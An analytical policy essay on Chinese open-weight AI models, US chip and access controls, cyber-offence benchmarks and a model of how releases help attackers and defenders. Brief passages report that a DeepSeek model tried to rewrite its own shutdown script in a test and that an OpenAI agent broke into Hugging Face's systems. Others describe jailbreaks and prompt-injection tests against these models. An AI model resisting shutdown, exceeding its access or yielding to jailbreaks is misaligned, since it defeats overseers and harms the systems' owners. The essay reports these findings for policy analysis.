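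Foreign customers lost Fable for less than three weeks. But the order came without notice or published criteria, it made no exception for allies at first, and most customers had no claim under their contracts. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode to GPS, where the possibility that the United States might cut off its allies was enough, without an actual shutdown, to persuade Europe to build its own satellite navigation system, Galileo. France's president publicly warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

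Competitors immediately used the episode to promote their own models. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 within days and advertised it as a model that any business could download and keep. The Japanese lab Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as offering frontier capability without the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these announcements, along with Rio's, as responses to the order. Training such models takes months, so the order can have affected at most their timing and marketing.

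The adoption figures also show no clear sign that the order caused a sudden rush to open weights. Hugging Face's count of new Qwen derivatives stayed at roughly 180 to 210 a day from January to July, a period that includes the withdrawal. This is a weak test, since a company replacing Fable would want a much larger model than most Qwen derivatives and might take months to switch.

Open weights also protect users less than they might appear to. A copy a government already holds will keep working, but governments need new versions to keep up, and China could stop its companies from publishing them. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore treat open weights as one hedge among several, and also recommend that smaller countries negotiate guaranteed access to closed models, secure enough chips to run models themselves, and pool resources with their neighbours.

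### The July 2026 dispute over Chinese models

Moonshot unveiled K3 fifteen days after Anthropic restored Fable, and officials in Washington began discussing restrictions on Chinese open models. According to Huxiu's *35家公司联名* (2026), the options included sanctions and the Entity List, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called extracting American models' abilities intellectual property theft.

One argument for acting concerns distillation. If a Chinese lab copied an American model's abilities in breach of its terms, every American company that runs the resulting model benefits from the copying and takes business from the company that paid for the research. Another argument concerns security, because users can remove a model's safeguards once they have its weights. Feldgoise and colleagues add that each new user brings Beijing closer to its aim of becoming the world's leading supplier of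 advanced AI.

Two groups of companies objected. On July 22 the Little Tech Association, which represents American start-ups, sent the White House and officials including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a letter with 179 signatories. According to 张颖's summary, nearly half of the start-ups surveyed had products that ran directly on Chinese open models, and a full ban would put many of them out of business. The start-ups have an interest in this claim, but they would also have to rebuild their products.

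Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) sets out its argument:

- Open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can recall them and modified versions are hard to trace.
- Defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use, so a ban would be the wrong response.
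- Relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.
- Distillation is a common and legitimate technique, and the law should target unlawful extraction rather than the technique itself.

OpenAI signed soon after the first version appeared. Anthropic, which had made the most detailed accusations of distillation, had not signed by the end of July. More than 270 organisations had signed by August 3, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

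Huxiu points out that the signatories have a commercial reason to agree. If businesses could get strong AI only from a few labs' APIs, those labs would gain power over the companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model, whichever country the model comes from.

The letter is weak because it mostly defends open weights in general. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) reports its warning that restrictions could drive more users to Chinese systems. That is a good argument against limits on American open models, but it doesn't apply to a ban on Chinese ones. American companies could replace those with models from Meta, Nvidia or Reflection, although some replacements would probably be weaker or more expensive. The start-ups' letter addresses that drawback directly.

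The measures under discussion would also have had uneven effects. An Entity List entry restricts what Americans can sell to a company, but not what they can download from it. Zhipu was already on the list, but 张颖 reports that its GLM-5.2 gained users faster than any other model that Vercel, an American web-hosting company, tracked in 2026. Treasury sanctions would go further, because they could block the hosting agreements that K3's licence requires. Neither measure would affect a host in Malaysia or Brazil unless Washington also threatened its supply of chips.

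Commentators expected new federal rules by September 30 that would control access to models without banning Chinese ones outright. American providers were still serving Chinese models when Feldgoise and colleagues published their article on November 21.

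## Whether misuse risk has moved to one country's releases

One argument for restricting Chinese open models in July 2026 was that criminals and hostile states could misuse them. Analysts judge such claims by marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing tools and models allow. If an attacker could do the same damage with a closed model or an open model from the year before, the new release adds little risk, even if its test scores are alarming.

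DeepSeek has adopted a version of this test. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that a policy the company published on December 3 requires separate approvals to offer a model online and to publish its weights. For the weights, DeepSeek will compare the model with the strongest open-weight model available at the time and with leading closed models available through an API. Each strong model a company publishes therefore makes the next release easier to justify, because it lowers that release's marginal risk.

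Chip controls have moved misuse risk towards Chinese releases only if open-weight releases add danger, Chinese developers account for more of that danger than they used to, and the controls are part of the reason. The evidence for the first two conditions is reasonable in cybersecurity but thin in biology. The third condition has the weakest support in every area.

### Cyber skill

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the model that Zhipu published on June 16. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It tested the closed American models with their outer filters switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores.

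| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on known browser flaws) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA (graduate science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME (competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

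GLM-5.2 matches the American models on science and mathematics questions, where every model scores near the maximum, but its ExploitBench score is less than half of Mythos Preview's. General rankings are therefore a poor guide to misuse risk. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber skill similar to that of a closed model released four months earlier, and its overall ability similar to that of one released six months earlier. Epoch's figures for 2026 show the opposite, with open models further behind on cyber tasks than overall, so the choice of tests matters.

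The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares models on 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, and on simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on the short tasks and a model almost seven months older on the networks. In AISI's tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI trusts the network results less because it has only a few networks.

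In July, CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.2 scored 24%, slightly above its score in CAISI's earlier report. K3 built no exploits that could run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest American models built such exploits in an average of 20 tasks.

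The institutes also tested the models on a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best closed models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. The network has no human defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. CAISI concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access.

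*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security research company Irregular, is more positive about the model's skill. K3 solved several bounded challenges, including some in browser exploitation, and adapted published attack techniques well to new settings. The two results are compatible if K3 is better at reusing known methods than at building a complete exploit for a recent flaw.

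Zhipu closed much of the remaining gap in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. By Zhipu's own figures, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests the ability to find known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

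Outside tests are less flattering but agree that the model improved a great deal:

- Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic article, report that it can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. They also cite CAISI's finding on September 17 that no open-weight model had been more capable at cyber tasks.
- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its skill at developing attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).
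- Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the company's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it matters that the Japanese institute and Irregular agree. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, writes that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Barry's estimate suggests that the lag is still about six months, but the models that become public after that lag are now more skilled. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview from general release in April because of its cyber skill,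 and a comparable model was free to download by September.

GLM-5.3 is also far easier to run than K3. It has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article. At four bits each, they take up 160 gigabytes, which fits on three H100s with memory to spare, while K3 needs 20 H100s.

### Safeguards and biology

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so tests of what a model refuses describe only the version its developer published.

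Even that version often helps. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, including when testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks with no stated bad intent, and K3's safeguards did not stop such work either. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests using simple techniques. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

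Anthropic can add filters around the Claude models it hosts. In a test by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews. Users who run their own copy of the DeepSeek model can leave the filters out.

There is less evidence about biology. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI's test measures willingness and detail, not accuracy. On accuracy, a 2026 CNAS report that Huxiu published in Chinese cites DeepSeek R1's score of 38.6% on a virology test, compared with a human average of 22.6%. That score doesn't show whether R1 could help a novice through laboratory work, or what it adds beyond textbooks or closed models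 of the same age.

Chinese models do not do worse on every security test. CAISI tried to hijack GLM-5.2 by planting instructions in the emails and documents it read. None of the publicly known attacks worked, though attacks tailored to the model succeeded sooner than they did against closed American models.

### American open models

The Chinese models GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each led open-weight models in cyber skill when they were released. This supports the claim that the marginal risk from open models now comes mostly from China, at least in cybersecurity. American open models were weaker during the same months, so publishing them added less danger. The House committee's November 20 report also concludes that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want.

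But Meta had published Muse Spark Open five weeks earlier, and users may rate it as highly as K3 in votes on chat answers. Those votes are a poor guide to how well a model can build exploits, as the gap between GLM-5.2's science and cyber scores shows. If testers found Muse Spark Open as capable as GLM-5.3 at cyber tasks, China's releases would account for a smaller share of the misuse risk, but the total risk would be no lower.

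Developers can differ most in what they do before they publish a model's weights. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models by fine-tuning them for harmful uses before it released them in 2025. Zhipu gave vetted security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. Moonshot immediately offered K3 as an online service and published the weights 11 days later. Once the weights are public, the US government has no more power to recall an American model than a Chinese one.

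### Recorded misuse

In the clearest case so far, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. The House committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese-made, open-source tool for probing networks, powered by a DeepSeek model.

The case shows that criminals use Chinese models. It would count as marginal risk only if the attacker could not have done as well with a different model, and price may be one reason to think that. At list prices, AISI estimates that an attack run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro gets less far in each run, but about 70 runs with it cost as much as one with Opus. These figures exclude staff, access to the target and all other attack costs.

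Another incident from 2026 points the other way. In July, an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later identified one of its own internal research models, which it had been running with reduced safeguards, as the main cause. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker with closed commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack code. The team completed the analysis with its own copy of GLM-5.2, which also kept the evidence inside the company.

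GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, helped investigate the damage caused by a closed American one. Commey notes that nobody ran a matched comparison, so the case doesn't show how much difference GLM-5.2 made. Two incidents are also far too few to compare misuse rates for open and closed models.

### Who a delay affects

Commey's paper gives the most explicit account of how an open release can help attackers and defenders at the same time. It starts from a lab that already has a model useful for both attack and defence. If the lab withholds the weights, other people can still get a substitute by stealing or distilling a model, building their own, or downloading one from a competitor. The paper assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate, λ, per year. The chance that a group still has none after t years is then e^(−λt), and this is also the share of the model's usefulness,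 q, that a release would add:

added capability = q × e^(−λt)

In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, get a substitute at a rate (λ) of 0.95 a year. The rate for defenders, many of whom have little money, is 0.70. The average wait is 1/λ, or about 1.05 years for the adversaries and 1.43 for the defenders. Casual misusers have hardly any way of getting a substitute, so their rate is close to zero.

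| Group | Chance of having a substitute after one year | Added by release, as a share of usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | e^(−0.95) = 0.39 |
| Defenders | 50% | e^(−0.70) = 0.50 |
| Casual misusers | Near 0% | Nearly 1 |

After a year, a release therefore helps casual misusers most. It also helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated adversaries, most of whom would have had something similar anyway.

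The comparison also depends on q, how useful the model is to each group. Commey's baseline sets q at 1.10 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.95 for defenders, which narrows the defenders' lead at one year to 0.47, against 0.43 for adversaries. The two groups gain equally after about seven months, when 1.10 × e^(−0.95t) = 0.95 × e^(−0.70t). Before then, the release helps adversaries more than defenders.

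The result reverses when defenders find substitutes much faster than adversaries. In Commey's example, the rates are 1.5 a year for defenders and 0.2 for adversaries, and release adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders. The argument for openness therefore depends on which group can find substitutes more easily, which nobody has measured.

A policy also has to weigh attackers' gains against defenders' gains, since a unit of capability may do more harm when attackers have it than good when defenders do. Commey compares four policies: keeping the model closed, giving selected defenders a head start before publication, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with almost none. In Commey's model, safeguards that experts can remove still have some value because they deter casual misusers. With the baseline values, a head start of 1.72 years is the best policy, slightly ahead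 of immediate publication with safeguards, and publishing with almost no safeguards is the worst.

The ranking changes easily with the values chosen. Commey tried 2,048 combinations, and publishing with safeguards ranked first in 44% of them, the head start in 31%, closed access in 18% and minimal safeguards in 7%. Closed access ranked first in 8% of combinations when the ranges of values were narrow and in 32% when they were wide. Commey calls the values illustrative and doesn't treat these shares as probabilities.

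One part of the model can be applied to a real release. For a head start to work, defenders must get their protections running before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights are public. With defenders deploying at a rate of μ and a head start of τ years, the probability is:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5 a year, which means a deployment takes about five months on average. With λ at 0.95 and the two-week head start that Zhipu gave its partners, the probability is 9%. A six-month head start would raise it to 60%. Zhipu's delay may have been useful for testing the model, but it was probably too short for most defenders to fix anything.

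### A slower supply of substitutes

Commey discusses chip controls only briefly, noting that they may slow the training of future substitutes but can't stop a Chinese lab from publishing weights it has already trained. The calculation below extends the model beyond Commey's paper.

The rate λ is the sum of the rates for each route to a substitute, such as theft, distillation and foreign releases. Slower Chinese releases would reduce one part of that sum. Suppose Chinese open-weight models contribute 0.30 a year, an invented number, to every group's rate. Casual misusers then have a rate of 0.30 instead of Commey's near-zero one, because they can also download the models for free. Now suppose a chip shortage halves the contribution to 0.15, as it might if major releases came once a year instead of every six months.

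| Group | Rate before | Rate after | Substitute within a year, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 0.80 | 61% | 55% | −6 points |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.55 | 50% | 42% | −8 points |
| Casual misusers | 0.30 | 0.15 | 26% | 14% | −12 points |

On these assumptions, slower Chinese releases mostly hold back casual misusers, which improves safety. They also hurt defenders slightly more than they hurt sophisticated adversaries, who have more alternatives. A defender such as Hugging Face's incident team would have to wait longer for a model it could run itself.

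The slowdown would also increase the risk added by other open releases, because misusers would have fewer substitutes. After a year, 86% of an American open-weight model's usefulness to casual misusers would be unavailable from other models, up from 74%. A successful chip policy would therefore strengthen the case for caution about American releases.

The extension has two main weaknesses. It assumes that Chinese models contribute equally for every group, which is probably wrong because casual misusers don't have the hardware to run a model like K3 and would need a company to host it. Commey's model also assumes that groups find substitutes independently, whereas a published AI model becomes available to everyone on the same day. The percentages for each group still hold, but Commey's model can't be used to estimate how often one group has a substitute while the other doesn't.

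### Do the controls buy time?

Supporters of the controls can argue that delaying Chinese models also delays dangerous ones. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and defenders have used it. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software between April and September 2026.

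Commey's formula for a head start gives a rough estimate of the value of extra time. Suppose defenders get access to a closed model five months before an equivalent Chinese open model is released. Leaving Chinese releases out of the adversaries' rate, to avoid counting them twice, lowers it to 0.65, and the probability that a defender deploys protection in time is then 58%. By the earlier formula, halving Chinese developers' compute would add two to three months to the lag. A lag of seven and a half months would raise the probability to 68%. This ten-percentage-point gain is worthwhile, but it depends on the invented contribution of 0.30 and on Commey's illustrative rates.

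The main objection is that the gap AISI measured shrank from 6–10 months to 4–7 months while the controls were in force. Zhipu then reached the top of the open-weight cyber rankings with a model about a ninth of K3's size, which suggests that a lab can do well in one field without the largest training runs.

The best reply is that the gap might have shrunk further without the controls, since faster progress alone shortens a lag. Kimi K3's results also give the case for controls some support. K3 came close to American models on many general tests but never managed the most serious kind of exploit, which the best closed models achieved about half the time. But that gap lasted only about a month if GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview. The argument for delay is sound in principle, but the delay so far looks like months, and it helps only the defenders who can use the closed models in the meantime.

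### Do the controls displace the risk?

Gomes argues that restricting access to models without offering a supervised alternative moves the risk somewhere less visible, because users turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud companies, or suppliers outside Western rules. Hall (2026) argues in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the popularity of Chinese open models shows the limits of safeguards that only the developer controls.

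Part of Gomes's evidence is that buyers evade the chip controls. US prosecutors, for example, broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. On the demand side, Gomes cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees were using banned AI tools.

This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, which isn't enough to show that misuse risk has moved. Smuggling would be evidence of this only if smuggled chips led to more dangerous releases than legal chips would have. The Gartner survey is about office rules and has little to do with export controls. Gomes also points to the growing number of models on Hugging Face, but that number would probably have grown anyway.

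A more basic problem is that Gomes's paper is mainly about restricting access to models, as the United States did when it made Anthropic withdraw Fable and Mythos in June. Chip controls don't restrict what American developers publish. If American companies leave open-weight releases to Chinese ones, it is mostly because they earn more from closed models. Chip controls would shift misuse risk to Chinese releases only if they made Chinese labs publish more than they otherwise would, and the evidence for that is weak.

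Gomes's own alternative, which is to build safeguards into the hardware, provides a better reply to the displacement argument. Chips could produce a tamper-resistant record of what they run, and data centres could limit large jobs that lack one. An international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would check compliance. This scheme would keep models widely available while letting someone supervise how people use them.

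But the scheme works only on chips that contain the safeguards, and export controls push Chinese labs towards Huawei's chips, which Washington has no say over. A Chinese lab whose models run well on Huawei hardware would help users avoid the scheme. On this view, the controls may deprive the United States of a future way to reduce misuse, even if they haven't raised the number of dangerous releases so far. Gomes accepts that chips already in use are a problem for the proposal. The scheme also wouldn't cover small models, which run on ordinary computers.

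### Do distillation and business choices matter more?

Some evidence suggests that Chinese models gain dangerous skills in ways that chip controls do little to prevent. The House committee's report finds that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry think GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Zhipu did not respond to Axios' request for comment, and outsiders can't confirm or refute such a claim from a model's answers alone.

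Business choices also matter. Zhipu chose to train GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks and publish it under the permissive MIT licence, which a lab with ten times as many chips could also have done. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for cyber tasks.

On this view, the right targets would be distillation and release decisions. DeepSeek's new policy could limit misuse more than a chip rule would, if the company applies it strictly. China's draft controls on exports of its most powerful models could too, if Beijing later made licences harder to get.

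The strongest reply is that distillation may pass on little skill at exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason for K3's weak results on them. This may be because closed models block requests for attack code, which leaves a student model few examples to learn from. A lab then has to teach the skill through large amounts of practice, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3, and that takes chips. Epoch also estimates that distillation saves compute several-fold at most, which would not make up for a tenfold shortage.

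Chip access and distillation should therefore both affect how soon dangerous skills become public. If new Chinese models fall further behind on cyber tasks before the February 2027 deadline for existing overseas rentals, the safeguards against distillation are the more likely cause. Chip controls become the more likely cause if the lag grows only in the second half of 2027, as labs finish models trained after they lost their rented chips.
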